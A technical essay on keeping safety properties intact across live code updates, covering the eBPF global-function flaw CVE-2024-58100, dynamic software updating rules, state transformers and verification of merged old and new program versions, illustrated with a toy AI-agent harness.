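OSV's *CVE-2024-58100* (2025) describes the hot swap. Suppose the original `adjust` only returns 0. The write in `filter` is then safe, and the verifier correctly accepts it. Someone later replaces `adjust` with an extension of the same type that calls `bpf_skb_pull_data`. The extension is also safe on its own, because it uses no old packet pointers, but `filter` now writes through a pointer that may be stale. Fixing only the first flaw would not have prevented this, because the verifier checked `filter` when the old `adjust` was in place.

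The proof about `filter` relied on `adjust` leaving packet pointers valid. This was true of the original body, but the contract did not state it, so the kernel had nothing to check the new function against. Both flaws date from Linux 5.6, which introduced global functions and extensions. The fixes are in 6.13 and, for older series, 6.12.25 and 6.6.90.

### Adding the effect to the contract

Zingerman considered three fixes. The "dumb" one was to forbid global functions from calling helpers that change packet data, which would have been too restrictive. The "simple" one was to scan the functions for such calls before the main verification. The "correct" one was to verify each function before its callers and record its effects during that check.

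Zingerman preferred the simple repair, but Nakryiko objected in the same discussion that it ignores dead code elimination. An eBPF program may contain code for features that a particular kernel lacks, and the verifier removes the branches that can't run there. A scan before verification still counts the calls in those branches. Nakryiko thought it would be better to pause the check of the main program at each call, verify the function and then continue, but conceded that this was a lot of work for one effect.

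The developers adopted the simple repair and accepted this drawback. Starovoitov, in *Merge branch 'bpf-track-changes_pkt_data-property-for-global-functions'*, merged Zingerman's patches in December 2024. They add a flag, `changes_pkt_data`, to each function. For a function f, the flag is

changes(f) = direct(f) ∨ changes(g₁) ∨ … ∨ changes(gₙ)

where direct(f) is true if f itself calls a helper that can change packet data, and g₁ to gₙ are the other functions that f calls. eBPF doesn't allow recursive calls, so the verifier can finish the flag for every function that f calls before it needs the flag for f. When it later checks a call to a global function whose flag is true, it discards what it knew about packet pointers, just as it does after a direct call to a helper.

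The kernel also uses the flag to decide which extensions can replace a function. A function that may change packet data can be replaced by any extension of the right type, but a function that doesn't change packet data can be replaced only by an extension that doesn't either. This is the condition eff′ ⊆ eff with a single possible effect. The kernel keeps the flag with the loaded program, so it can compare flags without verifying the caller again.

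Some eBPF programs make tail calls, which jump to another program looked up at run time. The verifier can't determine in advance what that program will do, so it treats every tail call as if it changes packet data.

### Declaring an effect in advance

A programmer may want a function that doesn't change packets now but might later be replaced by one that does. Zingerman recommends adding a helper call that has no practical effect, such as `bpf_skb_change_proto(skb, 0, 0)` or, for programs of the type libxdp handles, `bpf_xdp_adjust_meta(xdp, 0)`. The call still sets the flag, so the verifier makes callers test their packet pointers again after calling the function, and a later replacement can change the packet.

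This matters for the libxdp dispatcher, for example. Its placeholders, as the protocol document gives them, call no helpers, so under the new rule only programs that don't change packet data could replace them. The dispatcher would be safe even with programs that do change it, because it keeps no packet pointers between calls. Adding the harmless helper call to each placeholder would lift the restriction.

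It is an indirect way to write a contract, because a reader who doesn't know the rule might delete the call as useless. eBPF has a more direct notation for some requirements. Since Linux 6.8, programmers have been able to label an argument of a global function as non-null, for example. The eBPF documentation lists labels only for arguments, not for effects.

Programmers have to state some requirements themselves because no tool can work them out. A large packet may occupy several pieces of memory, and a program written for small packets may read only the first piece and miscalculate the packet's length, for example. The kernel can't determine from the code whether a program allows for this, so the programmer has to declare it with a flag on each program. libxdp sets the flag on the dispatcher only if every program the dispatcher will call has it.

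### Other effects

The verifier also didn't record whether a global function might sleep, meaning wait and let the processor do something else. eBPF programs sometimes run in sections where they must not sleep. In sections with interrupts or preemption disabled, the verifier avoided the problem by forbidding all calls to global functions. In RCU read sections, which are also protected, it allowed the calls without checking whether the function might sleep.

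*bpf: Summarize sleepable global subprogs* (Dwivedi, 2025) added a second flag, `might_sleep`, which the verifier computes in the same way. Programs can now call global functions from all these sections if the functions never sleep. According to Starovoitov's *Merge branch 'global-subprogs-in-rcu-preempt-irq-disabled-sections'*, an extension that might sleep can't replace a function that doesn't.

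The default matters when a contract omits an effect, as the two earlier treatments show. Forbidding the calls ruled out some harmless programs, and allowing them let unsafe ones through. A program still can't call a global function while holding a lock, partly because the function might take other locks.

The packet flag also depends on a complete list of the operations that change packet data. In June 2026, Yiyang Chen proposed a patch for writes through dynptrs, a kind of pointer whose size the kernel tracks at run time. Chen argued that some of these writes can change packet data without making the verifier discard old packet pointers, and that the function flags miss them too. In an earlier version of the patch, quoted by Starovoitov (2026) in *bpf: Fix packet pointer invalidation for skb dynptr writes*, Chen noted that the verifier counted only one function from the kernel's newer family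 of callable functions as changing packets. Starovoitov rejected a later version the same day, writing "Nothing to fix." The exchange doesn't settle whether Chen was right, but a missing entry in the list would have the same result as the original flaw.

### How serious was the flaw?

Three organisations have rated CVE-2024-58100 on the standard scale from 0 to 10. Red Hat's *CVE-2024-58100* lists the ratings side by side:

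| | Linux kernel | Red Hat | NVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 7.8 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Privileges an attacker needs | Low | High | Low |
| Harm to confidentiality | High | High | None |
| Harm to integrity | High | None | None |
| Harm to availability | High | High | High |

The kernel project explains its score in CVE (2025). An attacker needs two privileges, one to load eBPF programs and one to administer the network. Administrators often delegate these to containers, and ordinary container networking software holds them, so the attacker doesn't need full control of the machine. The attack doesn't depend on luck or timing. The attacker can read through the stale pointer to copy out kernel data, and can write through it to put a chosen value at a chosen offset in kernel memory and possibly take over the kernel.

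Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux to businesses, treats the same privileges as administrative and therefore hard to obtain. By default, its systems also prevent unprivileged users from loading eBPF programs. Red Hat calls its score preliminary. NVD, the US government's National Vulnerability Database, counts only the risk of a crash, and the comparison gives no reasons for that score.

The disagreement about privileges is reasonable, since the answer depends on how a machine's owner has set it up. Red Hat's rating of "None" for integrity is harder to defend. Red Hat itself writes that the flaw could corrupt kernel memory, and the example program does write through the stale pointer.

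### What to check again after a swap

The new body always needs checking. If `allowed` has new code, somebody has to show that this code meets either the old contract or a new one that satisfies the replacement rule. The new body may also call functions that the old one didn't, and each of those calls has to meet the called function's requirements.

Callers need checking again only if their proofs relied on more than the replaced function's contract. The verifier relies on more when it checks a call to a static function, because it follows the call into the body. A new body could invalidate that check even if the function's type stayed the same, which is a good reason to let extensions replace only global functions. Unstated assumptions are more dangerous because nobody knows to look for them. The check of `filter` appeared to rely only on the signature of `adjust`, and nobody reported that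 it relied on more for almost five years.

If the new contract breaks the replacement rule, the direct callers need new proofs. Suppose the new `allowed` guarantees only that `dest` was on the list when the program started. If the operator can remove destinations during a run, the harness might now send to a removed destination. Somebody has to prove the loop again or change it. If the loop still keeps its own contract, the functions that call it don't need new proofs.

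### How incremental verifiers track dependencies

An incremental verifier does this bookkeeping automatically. It works much like the Rust compiler's incremental compilation, except that it reuses proofs instead of compiled code. For the toy harness, it might go like this:

1. When the verifier proves `run`, it stores a list of what the proof used. The list contains the body and contract of `run`, and the contracts of `plan`, `allowed` and `send`. It does not contain their bodies. The verifier also stores a fingerprint of each item, a short number computed from the text, which will almost certainly change if the text does.
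2. When somebody replaces `allowed`, the verifier computes the fingerprints again and compares them with the stored ones.
3. If only the body of `allowed` has changed, the verifier proves `allowed` again and keeps the proof of `run`.
4. If the contract has changed too, the verifier marks the proof of `run` as out of date and tries to prove it again. Functions that call `run` are affected only if the contract of `run` changes as well.

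Fingerprints can cause unnecessary rechecking. If the programmer strengthens what `allowed` guarantees, the text of its contract changes and the proof of `run` is marked out of date, even though the replacement rule shows that it still holds. A verifier could first try to prove that the new contract satisfies the rule, and recheck the callers only if that fails.

Some tools infer part of a contract from the function's body, as Linux does with `changes_pkt_data`. The tool then has to recompute that part after every change to the body, because the contract may have changed without anyone editing it. Inferring a contract can also turn an unintended property of the function into a requirement. If an early version of a function doesn't change packets only because nobody has finished writing it, the kernel will reject a finished version that does. The programmer can avoid this with the harmless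 helper call.

Linux keeps a simpler record than an incremental verifier would, storing each function's effects but not which callers rely on them. If `filter` never used `p` after calling `adjust`, the new `adjust` would be safe, but the kernel would still refuse it. With a full record of what the proof about `filter` used, the kernel could accept the replacement, but it would have to store more for every loaded program and do more work at each swap.

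Dependency tracking of either kind works only for facts that the verifier records. Before the repair, Linux did not record that a caller could depend on packets staying in place, so even a complete list of the contracts used in checking `filter` would have given no reason to check it again.

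## How a swap in mid-run can break a property both versions satisfy

A live update can break a safety property even if the old program and the new one both satisfy it. Suppose the programmer of the toy harness has put the test for approved destinations inside `send`:

```
# old version
def plan(history):
    return model(history)

def send(dest, msg):
    if dest in approved:
        network_write(dest, msg)
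```

This version silently drops a message to a forbidden destination. The programmer would rather have the harness ask the model again, so the new version does the test in `plan`:

```
# new version
def plan(history):
    while True:
        dest, msg = model(history)
        if dest in approved:
            return dest, msg

def send(dest, msg):
    network_write(dest, msg)
```

The main loop is the same in both versions:

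```
def run():
    history = []
    while True:
        dest, msg = plan(history)
        send(dest, msg)
        history.append((dest, msg))
```

Run from the start, either version sends messages only to destinations on the operator's list L. Now suppose the update takes effect partway through a pass of the loop:

1. `run` calls the old `plan`. The model proposes `evil.example`, which isn't on L, and `plan` returns it untested.
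2. The runtime binds `plan` and `send` to their new bodies.
3. `run` calls the new `send`, which writes the message to the network without testing the destination.

This is a mixed-version run, in which some steps execute old code and others new. The old version's proof relies on `send` rejecting forbidden destinations, and the new version's proof relies on `plan` never returning one. In this run, the old `plan` returned a forbidden destination and the new `send` didn't reject it.

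The contracts show the problem too. The new `send` requires `dest` to be in L, whereas the old one required nothing, so the swap breaks the replacement rule and `run` needs a new proof. That proof is easy to write because the new `plan` guarantees what the new `send` requires, but it covers only passes that begin with the new `plan`. The operator could therefore install the new `plan`, let the loop finish its current pass, and then install the new `send`. Until then, both the new `plan` and the old `send` would test the destination, which does no harm. If the operator installed the new `send` first, neither function would test the destination until the new `plan` was installed.

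An agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, so an update that arrives at a random moment will often arrive during a call to `plan`. Installing it then has the same result.

### Steps that move between functions

OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote machines, reportedly had a fault of this kind. Between two releases, its developers moved the code that verifies the user from one function to the function that runs just before it. A server updated between the two calls would have run the old version of the earlier function and the new version of the later one, so it would never have verified the user.

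Neamtiu, Hicks and colleagues at the University of Maryland found similar cases while working on Ginseng, their system for updating C programs as they run. *Contextual Effects for Version-Consistent Dynamic Software Updating and Safe Concurrent Programming* gives an example based on changes to the file server vsftpd. In the old version, the function that handles a command also logs it. In the new version, the function that runs the whole session logs the command after the handler returns. If the update happens after the old session function has started on a command but before it calls the handler, the old session function calls the new handler, and neither logs the command.

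A swap in mid-run can also make a program repeat an action. *Safe and Timely Dynamic Updates for Multi-threaded Programs* (Neamtiu and Hicks, 2009) describes a server that logs each event in a function called `process`. The new version logs it in `clean`, which runs next. Each version logs an event once, but an update between the two calls makes the server log it twice.

Whether a mixed-version run skips a step or repeats it depends on where the new version moves the step. When two functions run one after the other, moving a step to the earlier function can lead to a skip, and moving it to the later one can lead to a repeat. When one function calls the other, the caller finishes in its old version, so moving a step from the called function to its caller can lead to a skip, and moving it the other way can lead to a repeat. If the step tests the destination, only skipping it can do harm, but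 if it makes a payment, repeating it is probably worse.

### Waiting until no changed function is active

The most common timing rule, activeness safety, allows an update only when none of the functions it changes is active. It guarantees that the update causes no type errors, provided the new version has none of its own. For example, if an update gives `send` a third parameter, it must also change every function that calls `send`. The rule then ensures that none of those callers is still running with the old two-argument call.

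The rule ignores functions that have already returned. In the toy harness, the update changes `plan` and `send` but not `run`. If the update arrives during a call to `plan`, the rule delays it until `plan` returns. No changed function is active then, so a runtime that installs the update as soon as the rule permits will do so just before the call to `send`, which is where the swap breaks the property.

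One remedy is to put the loop body in its own function, say `step`, and treat `step` as changed whenever an update changes anything it calls. The rule then delays the update until the whole pass finishes.

The rule can also block updates forever, because some functions never return. In *Evaluating Dynamic Software Update Safety using Systematic Testing*, Hayden, Smith and colleagues found that the rule would have blocked every update they studied, across three servers, because each one changed `main`. `main` is the function where a C program starts, and it stays active until the program ends. The researchers avoided the problem by treating the startup code as separate functions, which have returned by the time the server reaches its main loop.

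Moving startup code into its own function created a new fault in OpenSSH. In version 3.7.1p2, `serverloop2` sets a global pointer and then uses it. Version 3.8p1 sets the pointer earlier, in the startup code of the function that leads to `serverloop2`. If the update happens after the old startup code has run but before the call to `serverloop2`, the new `serverloop2` uses a pointer that was never set, and the server crashes. The activeness rule, which refuses updates to functions that are still running, would have refused this one if the startup code had still been part of the active function. It allowed the update because the separate startup function had already returned.

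### Allowing changes to active code

In *Mutatis Mutandis*, Stoyle, Hicks and colleagues (2007) wanted to update functions that were still running, because otherwise they could not have changed the main loops of the servers they worked on. They developed a rule called con-freeness in Proteus, a small formal language for studying live updates. The rule allows old code to keep running after an update as long as it never depends on the old form of something whose type has changed.

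Suppose an active function is about to read the second field of a record, and an update reduces the record to one field. The new version of the function reads only that field, so the new program is correct. But the active call is still running the old code, which will try to read the missing field. Con-freeness forbids the update here. It would allow the update if the remaining old code only passed the record to other functions, because that doesn't depend on the record's fields.

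Ginseng does most of this work at compile time. For each update point p, the compiler finds D(p), the set of functions, variables and types that code already on the stack may still use in a way that depends on their form. If C is the set of those whose type the update changes, then the runtime allows the update at p only if

C ∩ D(p) = ∅

Stoyle and colleagues preferred this to inspecting the program's state when an update arrives. If an update fails under inspection, the operator can't easily tell whether it would succeed a moment later or never. The compiler's sets can show in advance which update points would accept a given change.

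Con-freeness and activeness safety both guarantee that an update causes no type errors, but con-freeness gives less protection against skipped steps. The toy update changes no types, so C is empty and the rule allows the swap anywhere, even in the middle of `plan`. Most updates change few types. Stoyle and colleagues counted 2,673 changes to function bodies over 27 releases of OpenSSH, but only 195 changes to function types.

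Hayden and colleagues found a failure that can occur when vsftpd 2.0.1 is updated to the next version. In 2.0.1, the function that receives an uploaded file also sends the client a success code. In the next version, its caller sends the code. If the update happens after the caller has started but before it calls the receiving function, the old caller runs with the new receiving function. Neither sends the code, and the client waits until the transfer times out. Activeness safety forbids an update at that point because the changed caller is active, but con-freeness allows it because neither function's type has changed.

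### Running a whole block in one version

Both rules check individual functions, but the toy failure involves the order in which two functions run. Neamtiu (2008), in *Practical Dynamic Software Updating*, observes that programmers write the body of an event loop assuming it will run in a single version. Version consistency enforces this assumption. The programmer marks a block of code as a transaction, and the system allows an update inside the block only if the whole block still behaves as if it had run in one version.

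The compiler calculates two sets for each possible update point. The prior effects, α, are the functions and variables that the block may already have used, and the future effects, ω, are those it may still use. A function that is active belongs to both. If ε is the set of functions and variables that the update changes, then the rule allows the update when

α ∩ ε = ∅ or ω ∩ ε = ∅

If the block has used nothing that the update changes, its steps so far would have been the same in the new version, so the whole block can count as new. If it will use nothing that the update changes, the whole block can count as old. For the toy harness, with the loop body marked as a block and ε = {`plan`, `send`}, this gives:

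| Moment of the swap | α ∩ ε | ω ∩ ε | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before `plan` | Empty | `plan`, `send` | Allowed, and the pass is new |
| During `plan` | `plan` | `plan`, `send` | Refused |
| Between `plan` and `send` | `plan` | `send` | Refused |
| During `send` | `plan`, `send` | `send` | Refused |
| After `send` | `plan`, `send` | Empty | Allowed, and the pass is old |

Neamtiu and colleagues proved that any program that satisfies their type system runs each block in a single version of the code. In the type system for C programs, if an update has a state transformer, the transformer's reads and writes count as part of ε. Otherwise, a block could use the same data both before and after its conversion.

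The guarantee depends on how the programmer marks the blocks. If `plan` and `send` were in separate blocks, the update could happen between them. Adding a larger block around both wouldn't help, because an outer block ignores the effects of any blocks inside it. The researchers chose this rule so that a program could, for example, update a hash table between two uses of it. They acknowledge that a stricter rule might sometimes be more natural, and it would be for a safety check.

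The rule can also refuse harmless updates. If an update corrected a spelling mistake in the prompt that `plan` uses and lengthened a timeout in `send`, mixing the versions would do no damage, but both functions would still be in ε. Neamtiu and colleagues tried the rule on 12 updates to vsftpd, with 344 to 484 possible update points in each version. The rule allowed only 8 or 9 points for ten of the updates, and 33 and 146 for the other two. For one update, all 484 points were free of type errors, but only 8 were also version-consistent. Some refusals came from an imprecise analysis that treated a large record as a single item, so using one field early in a block and another later counted as a conflict.

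Neamtiu and colleagues considered recording what each block actually used as it ran, which would be more precise. The system could then install the update immediately and undo the block if the versions conflicted. They rejected this partly because a program can't undo its input and output. In the toy harness, the message to `evil.example` would already have been sent.

### One task at a time in Linux

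Linux moves each task to a live patch separately. According to the Linux kernel documentation, many fixes are self-contained, such as an added boundary check, so the kernel could replace those functions one by one. Other patches change the order in which several functions take locks, or the meaning of a temporary data structure that they share. Those functions have to switch together, when the locks are free and the structure holds no data.

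The kernel's check of a sleeping task's stack comes from kpatch and applies activeness safety to a single task. The practice of switching a task when it leaves the kernel comes from another older system, kGraft. By then the task has finished its system call, so the whole call ran in one version.

The stack check gives less protection. A task can sleep in the middle of a system call, after one affected function has returned and before another has started. Neither function is then on the stack, so the kernel may switch the task to the new code for the rest of the call. The toy harness can send an unchecked message because of the same gap, so the patch's author has to consider whether the changed functions rely on one another.

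Switching each task to the new code separately also lets old and new code run on shared data at the same time. Suppose the old code takes lock A and then lock B, and the new code takes them in the opposite order. During the transition, an old task may hold A and wait for B while a new task holds B and waits for A, so neither can continue. A child task starts in the same version as its parent, and an interrupt handler uses the version of the task it interrupts, but these rules don't keep two unrelated tasks on the same version.

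A task that holds up the transition keeps running the old code, including any security flaw that the patch fixes. It also delays later patches, because the kernel allows only one patch in transition at a time. Administrators can look up the tasks responsible and can cancel the transition, which sends the other tasks back to the old code. Cancelling is itself an update in the opposite direction, so it may skip a step that the original patch could only have repeated.

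The alternative is to update all threads together when each has reached a safe point. Neamtiu and Hicks point out that with n update points in each of m threads, the programmer has to consider nᵐ combinations of update points. Making threads wait for one another can also cause a deadlock, since a stopped thread may hold a lock that another thread needs to reach its update point.

Neamtiu and Hicks therefore let threads continue working. The programmer marks one or two update points per thread, and the compiler uses version consistency to find stretches of code where an update would have the same effect as one at a marked point. A thread checks in at the start of such a stretch and checks out at the end, and the update takes effect once all threads are checked in. Neamtiu and Hicks tested this on 13 updates to three multi-threaded servers. Updates typically took effect in less than ten milliseconds.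 Without these techniques, some took several seconds and others never took effect.

### Testing the rules on real updates

Hayden and colleagues measured how often the timing rules fail in practice, using 25 updates based on successive releases of OpenSSH, vsftpd and the chat server ngIRCd. For each update, they ran system tests on the old version, applied the update at one moment during a test, and recorded whether the test still passed. They repeated this for every moment at which the program was about to call a function. They used only tests that both versions should pass, so the update was normally the cause of any failure.

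This produced 14.2 million combinations of test, update and moment. Many were equivalent. For example, if an update doesn't change a function, updating just before a call to it has the same result as updating just after. Skipping these duplicates cut the OpenSSH runs by 95%, though the rest still took about 600 hours of processor time.

The researchers compared activeness safety and con-freeness with points that they had chosen by hand, at the start of each main loop. There were three of these in OpenSSH, two in vsftpd and one in ngIRCd. They did not test version consistency. The table gives the number of failures, followed by the number of moments at which the rule allowed the update:

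| Program | Updates | No rule | Con-freeness | Activeness safety | Hand-chosen points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH | 10 | 1,435,699 of 8,053,695 | 46,783 of 2,420,979 | 495 of 1,683,797 | 0 of 7,599 |
| vsftpd | 8 | 128,324 of 3,932,642 | 2,194 of 1,733,397 | 0 of 931,751 | 0 of 1,240 |
| ngIRCd | 7 | 308,462 of 2,226,651 | 98 of 976,722 | 0 of 333,580 | 0 of 2,521 |
| Total | 25 | 1,872,485 of 14,212,988 | 49,075 of 5,131,098 | 495 of 2,949,128 | 0 of 11,360 |

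With no rule, about 13% of the runs failed. Con-freeness reduced this to about 1% of the runs it allowed, and activeness safety to about one in 6,000. Type errors were the most common cause of the no-rule failures that the researchers examined. The seven updates that changed no types or function signatures caused only three failures in about 3.6 million runs, even with no rule.

That last figure offers limited reassurance about safety checks, because the tests mostly covered ordinary operations and left much of the error-handling code untested. The study therefore provides little evidence about how often an update disables a check that the tests never trigger.

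Hayden and colleagues conclude that hand-chosen points are the most effective. Their preference carries some weight because they had built Ginseng, which uses con-freeness instead. The absence of failures at these points is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers would have expected only about two in OpenSSH even if hand-chosen points failed as often as those that activeness safety allowed. A better argument for hand-chosen points is that a server at the start of its main loop has usually finished one request and not begun the next, so there is little work to divide between versions. The programmer also has to think about only a few points instead of thousands.

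Waiting for a pass of the loop to end delays the update. Most passes of the servers' loops took less than a millisecond, and the longest, in an OpenSSH test that deliberately slept, took about three seconds. An agent's pass includes at least one call to the model and perhaps a long-running tool, so an urgent repair might have to wait minutes. The operator could stop the agent from sending anything until the pass ends.

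### Data left over from the old version

Waiting until the end of a pass to swap prevents the loop from mixing old and new code, but the program's data still come from the old version. Suppose the toy harness keeps an outbox of messages waiting for the network. In the old version, `plan` puts every message in the outbox, and `send` tests the destination when it takes one out. In the new version, `plan` tests the destination before putting a message in the outbox, and `send` sends whatever is there without testing it.

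Suppose the update takes effect at the start of a pass, while a message to `evil.example` is still in the outbox. Neither function is active, no type has changed, and the pass will run entirely in the new version. All the timing rules allow the update, and a programmer choosing update points by hand would allow it too. The new `send` then takes the message from the outbox and sends it. The new version would never have put that message in the outbox, so its proof doesn't cover a state where the outbox contains it.

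The state transformer has to repair the data, here by removing every message whose destination isn't in `approved`. Proving the update safe includes showing that the transformer always produces a state the new code can rely on.

Sometimes other programs or people hold information that the transformer can't reach. Hayden (2012), in *Clear, Correct, and Efficient Dynamic Software Updates*, gives the example of a thermostat server that stores its target temperature in Fahrenheit. A new version uses Celsius, and its transformer converts the stored number. If a client sets the temperature to 68 just before the update and reads it just after, it gets 20. The conversion is correct, but the client can't detect that the unit has changed. Without the conversion, the client would get back 68, but the server would treat that number as Celsius.

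OpenSSH had a similar problem in the update from version 3.6.1p2 to 3.7.1p1. Hayden and colleagues found that the server sends the client a packet that the client later returns, and that the new version added two counts to the packet's format. If the server was updated before the packet came back, the new version received it in the old format and couldn't read it. Activeness safety and con-freeness both allowed this, and no transformer on the server could change a packet that the client was holding. The new server would have to accept the old format for a while, or the update would have to wait until the packet came back.

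## How an update itself can be proved safe

In the outbox example, all the timing rules allowed the update because they depend only on which code is running. To prove an update safe, the programmer also has to reason about the data. The existing proofs about the old and new versions can supply most of this proof if the programmer also proves something about the state transformer, which connects the two versions.

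### The invariant condition

The proof about the toy harness relied on an invariant, a statement that stays true at every step. Let I be the set of states that satisfy the old version's invariant, I′ the set that satisfy the new version's, and U the set of states in which the program is at an update point. The property holds across the swap if:

1. Every starting state of the old code c is in I, and every step of c from a state in I leads to another state in I.
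2. Every step of the new code c′ from a state in I′ leads to another state in I′.
3. None of these steps does the bad thing.
4. For every state s that is in both I and U, T(s) is in I′, and T doesn't do the bad thing while it runs.

The run stays in I until the swap, so the state sₖ at the swap is in I. That state is also in U, so T(sₖ) is in I′, and the run stays in I′ from then on.

The first three items come from the proofs of the two versions, and only the fourth is new. The programmer doesn't have to repeat the old check and can rely on it to assume that sₖ is in I when proving the transformer correct. The new version's proof also shows that c′ starts in I′, but the swapped run doesn't use this because it enters c′ through T.

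In the outbox example, I requires only that `approved` equals L, because the old `send` tests each message as it takes it out. I′ also requires every message in the outbox to have a destination in L. This transformer satisfies the fourth item:

```
def transform():
    global outbox
    outbox = [(dest, msg) for dest, msg in outbox
              if dest in approved]
```

The old state is in I, so `approved` equals L when the transformer runs, and only messages to members of L remain in the outbox. A transformer that changed nothing would fail, because a state in I can have a message to `evil.example` in its outbox.

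The old invariant is sometimes too weak to prove the fourth item. For example, the old harness might also keep a list, `sent`, of the destinations it has written to. The new harness might have a list, `trusted`, which T copies from `sent`, and skip the test for any destination on that list. Every destination in `sent` is in L, but the fourth item doesn't follow from the old invariant, because that invariant doesn't mention `sent`. Someone has to prove a stronger invariant for the old code, which the old version's own safety proof didn't need.

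If a property depends on history, the state must record that history. For first-come-first-served, the state must include the order in which requests arrived, and T must preserve that order.

### Old code that has not finished

The second item covers the steps of c′, but after a swap, active calls may still have to finish in old code. The programmer therefore also has to show that this remaining old code, which now calls new functions, does nothing bad and leaves the program in I′.

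How hard this is depends on the update point. In the harness where the update moves the test from `send` to `plan`, `run` is active throughout but is the same in both versions. If the swap happens at the top of the loop, the remaining code consists of complete passes, which the new version's proof already covers. If it happens between `plan` and `send`, the remaining code begins by calling the new `send` with an untested `dest`.

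The transformer can't repair this because, in Hayden and colleagues' formal language, it can use global variables, such as `outbox`, but not the local variables of an active call, such as `dest`. The programmer has to remove that update point.

An update can also leave no old code running. *A Formal Study on Backward Compatible Dynamic Software Updates* (Shen and Bazzi, 2015) defines a state mapping from the old program's data and current step to data and a step in the new program. The four items are then sufficient as they stand, but someone has to decide which step of the new program corresponds to each step of the old one. *Behavioural Properties and Dynamic Software Update for Concurrent Programs* (Anderson, 2013) describes two ways of doing this in practice. One rewrites the active calls on the stack, using conversion code that takes specialist knowledge to write. The other loads the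 whole new program and starts it at a chosen point, skipping any initialisation that would erase the existing data.

No mapping can change what the program has already sent. Shen and Bazzi point out that earlier input and output remain part of the run, which is a problem for bug fixes. If the faulty `allowed` has already let a message go to `badexample.com`, no update can make the whole run satisfy the property. An update can guarantee at most that nothing bad happens after the swap. The invariant condition still works for this weaker aim, but now the invariant I can be any true description of the old program's states, and the third item has to hold only for the new code.

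### Which behaviour an update should preserve

Early definitions of a correct update were meant to apply to all programs. According to Hayden and colleagues, Kramer and Magee (1990) required the updated program to preserve all the observable behaviour of the old one. Bloom and Day (1993) objected that this excludes bug fixes and new features. By Kramer and Magee's definition, repairing `allowed` would be an incorrect update, because the old harness sent messages to `badexample.com` and the new one doesn't.

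Gupta and colleagues' definition, which requires the program to eventually reach a state the new version could be in, allows both kinds of change. However, whether an update meets this definition is undecidable. Suppose an update arrives while an old function is partway through a long computation, in a state the new version could never be in. The update is valid only if the computation ends, and no procedure can decide for every computation whether it ends.

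The vsftpd update that limited connections per host showed that this definition is both too strict and too loose. Researchers also disagree about what should replace it for this update. Zhang, Ogata and Futatsugi (2013), in *Formalization and Verification of Behavioral Correctness of Dynamic Software Updates*, give as one desired property that the number of connections from a host never exceeds the limit after the update. Hayden and colleagues expect the server to keep its active connections, and would let the programmer specify whether all, some or none survive. If a host already has more connections than the new limit allows, a server that keeps them all violates Zhang and colleagues' property as soon as it is updated.

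Under the invariant condition, I′ has to specify whether connections above the limit m can stay open after the swap. If I′ allows each host at most m connections, the transformer has to close the excess ones. If the operator wants to keep them, I′ has to be weaker, for example by limiting each host to m connections or the number it had at the swap, whichever is larger.

The weaker invariant must be proved separately, and the new code may violate it. Suppose the server refuses a connection only when the host's count equals m, rather than whenever it is at least m. This works in a fresh run, because the count rises by one at a time and stops at m. But if an update preserves m + 3 connections from one host, the count is already past m, and the server will accept any number of further connections from that host.

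Shen and Bazzi define a safe update from the point of view of the program's users, who may not know that anything has changed. The new version must accept every input that the old one accepted and, bug fixes aside, respond with the same output. They identified classes of change that meet this definition, such as improving a prompt message, initialising a variable that the old version left uninitialised, or stopping on an error where the old version carried on. In the real programs they studied, these classes accounted for an average of 32% of changes.

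### Client-oriented specifications

Hayden and colleagues call their tests with open values client-oriented specifications, because each describes the behaviour that a client should see. For a key-value store, which saves values under keys and looks them up again, one such specification is roughly:

```
k = any_int()
v = any_int()
set(k, v)
while any_bool():
    other_request(k)    # may read any key, but not overwrite k
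assert get(k) == v
```

The calls to `any_int` and `any_bool` stand for arbitrary values, so the specification covers every key, every value and any number of other requests in between. The update may take effect at any update point. If the transformer loses an entry, the assertion fails for some choice of values.

This specification is backward-compatible, meaning it holds for both versions and should hold across the update. A post-update specification describes something only the new version does. If the update adds a `delete` operation, for example, the specification might require that a key deleted after the update is gone. A conformable specification covers a changed interface. If the new `get` and `set` take a namespace as an extra argument, it might require old entries to appear in the default namespace.

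A programmer who already has specifications for each version can derive these three types from them mechanically. The programmer has to write others from scratch, including one for the vsftpd connections.

Tools that verify a single program can't check a client and a server that communicate over a network, so Hayden and colleagues replace the server's `main` function with the specification, which calls the server's functions directly. This leaves the main loop and the networking code unchecked. That may not matter much for a key-value store, but in the toy harness the main loop determines whether the test comes before the network write, so the specification would have to reproduce the loop exactly.

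### Merging the two versions into one program

Ordinary verification tools also assume that a program's code stays the same. Hayden and colleagues get around this by merging the old version, the new version and the transformer into one program that simulates the update. For the harness that moves its test from `send` to `plan`, the merged program would contain both versions of each function, along with this code:

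```
updated = False

def plan(history):
    if updated:
        return plan_new(history)
    return plan_old(history)

def send(dest, msg):
    if updated:
        return send_new(dest, msg)
    return send_old(dest, msg)

def update_point():
    global updated
    if not updated and any_bool():
        updated = True
        transform()
```

Old code calls `plan` and `send`, which run the old or new version depending on the flag. New code calls the new versions directly, because it runs only after the update. At each update point, the program arbitrarily either updates or continues without updating, so a tool that checks both options at every point covers every possible time for the update. A function that is running when the update happens needs no special treatment, because any later calls it makes go to the new functions.

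If the programmer puts an update point between `plan` and `send`, the tool can find the path on which nothing checks the destination. No such path exists if the only update point is at the top of the loop.

Hayden and colleagues proved that the merged program can violate an assertion if and only if the original program, with the update available, can violate it. The theorem assumes that the new version has all the old version's functions. To model removing a function, the programmer gives it a new body that always fails, so the tool reports old code that still calls it. The implementation treats a function whose type has changed in much the same way, so type errors become assertion failures.

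The proof and the implementation cover only single-threaded programs. Hayden and colleagues took the idea from KISS, a tool that converts multi-threaded programs into single-threaded ones for analysis, but leave updates to multi-threaded programs for later work.

### What Thor and Otter could check

Hayden and colleagues tried two existing tools on merged C programs. Thor attempts to prove that a specification holds in every case. Otter, a symbolic executor, runs the program with symbols in place of unknown values and explores the branches those values could lead to. It is easier to use than Thor and handles larger programs, but it gives less assurance.

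The test programs were a multiset server (a multiset can hold the same item more than once), a small key-value store, and Redis, a widely used key-value server with about 12,000 lines of C. Hayden and colleagues wrote updates for the two small programs, based on changes they had seen in real software. For Redis, they used the six updates between versions 1.3.6 and 1.3.12, four of which needed a transformer.

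| | Thor | Otter |
|---|---|---|
| Checks completed on the small merged programs | 7 of 17 | 17 of 17 |
| Checks completed on merged Redis | None, because Redis was too large | 24 of 24 |
| Average time compared with checking one version | 3.9 times as long | About 4 times as long |

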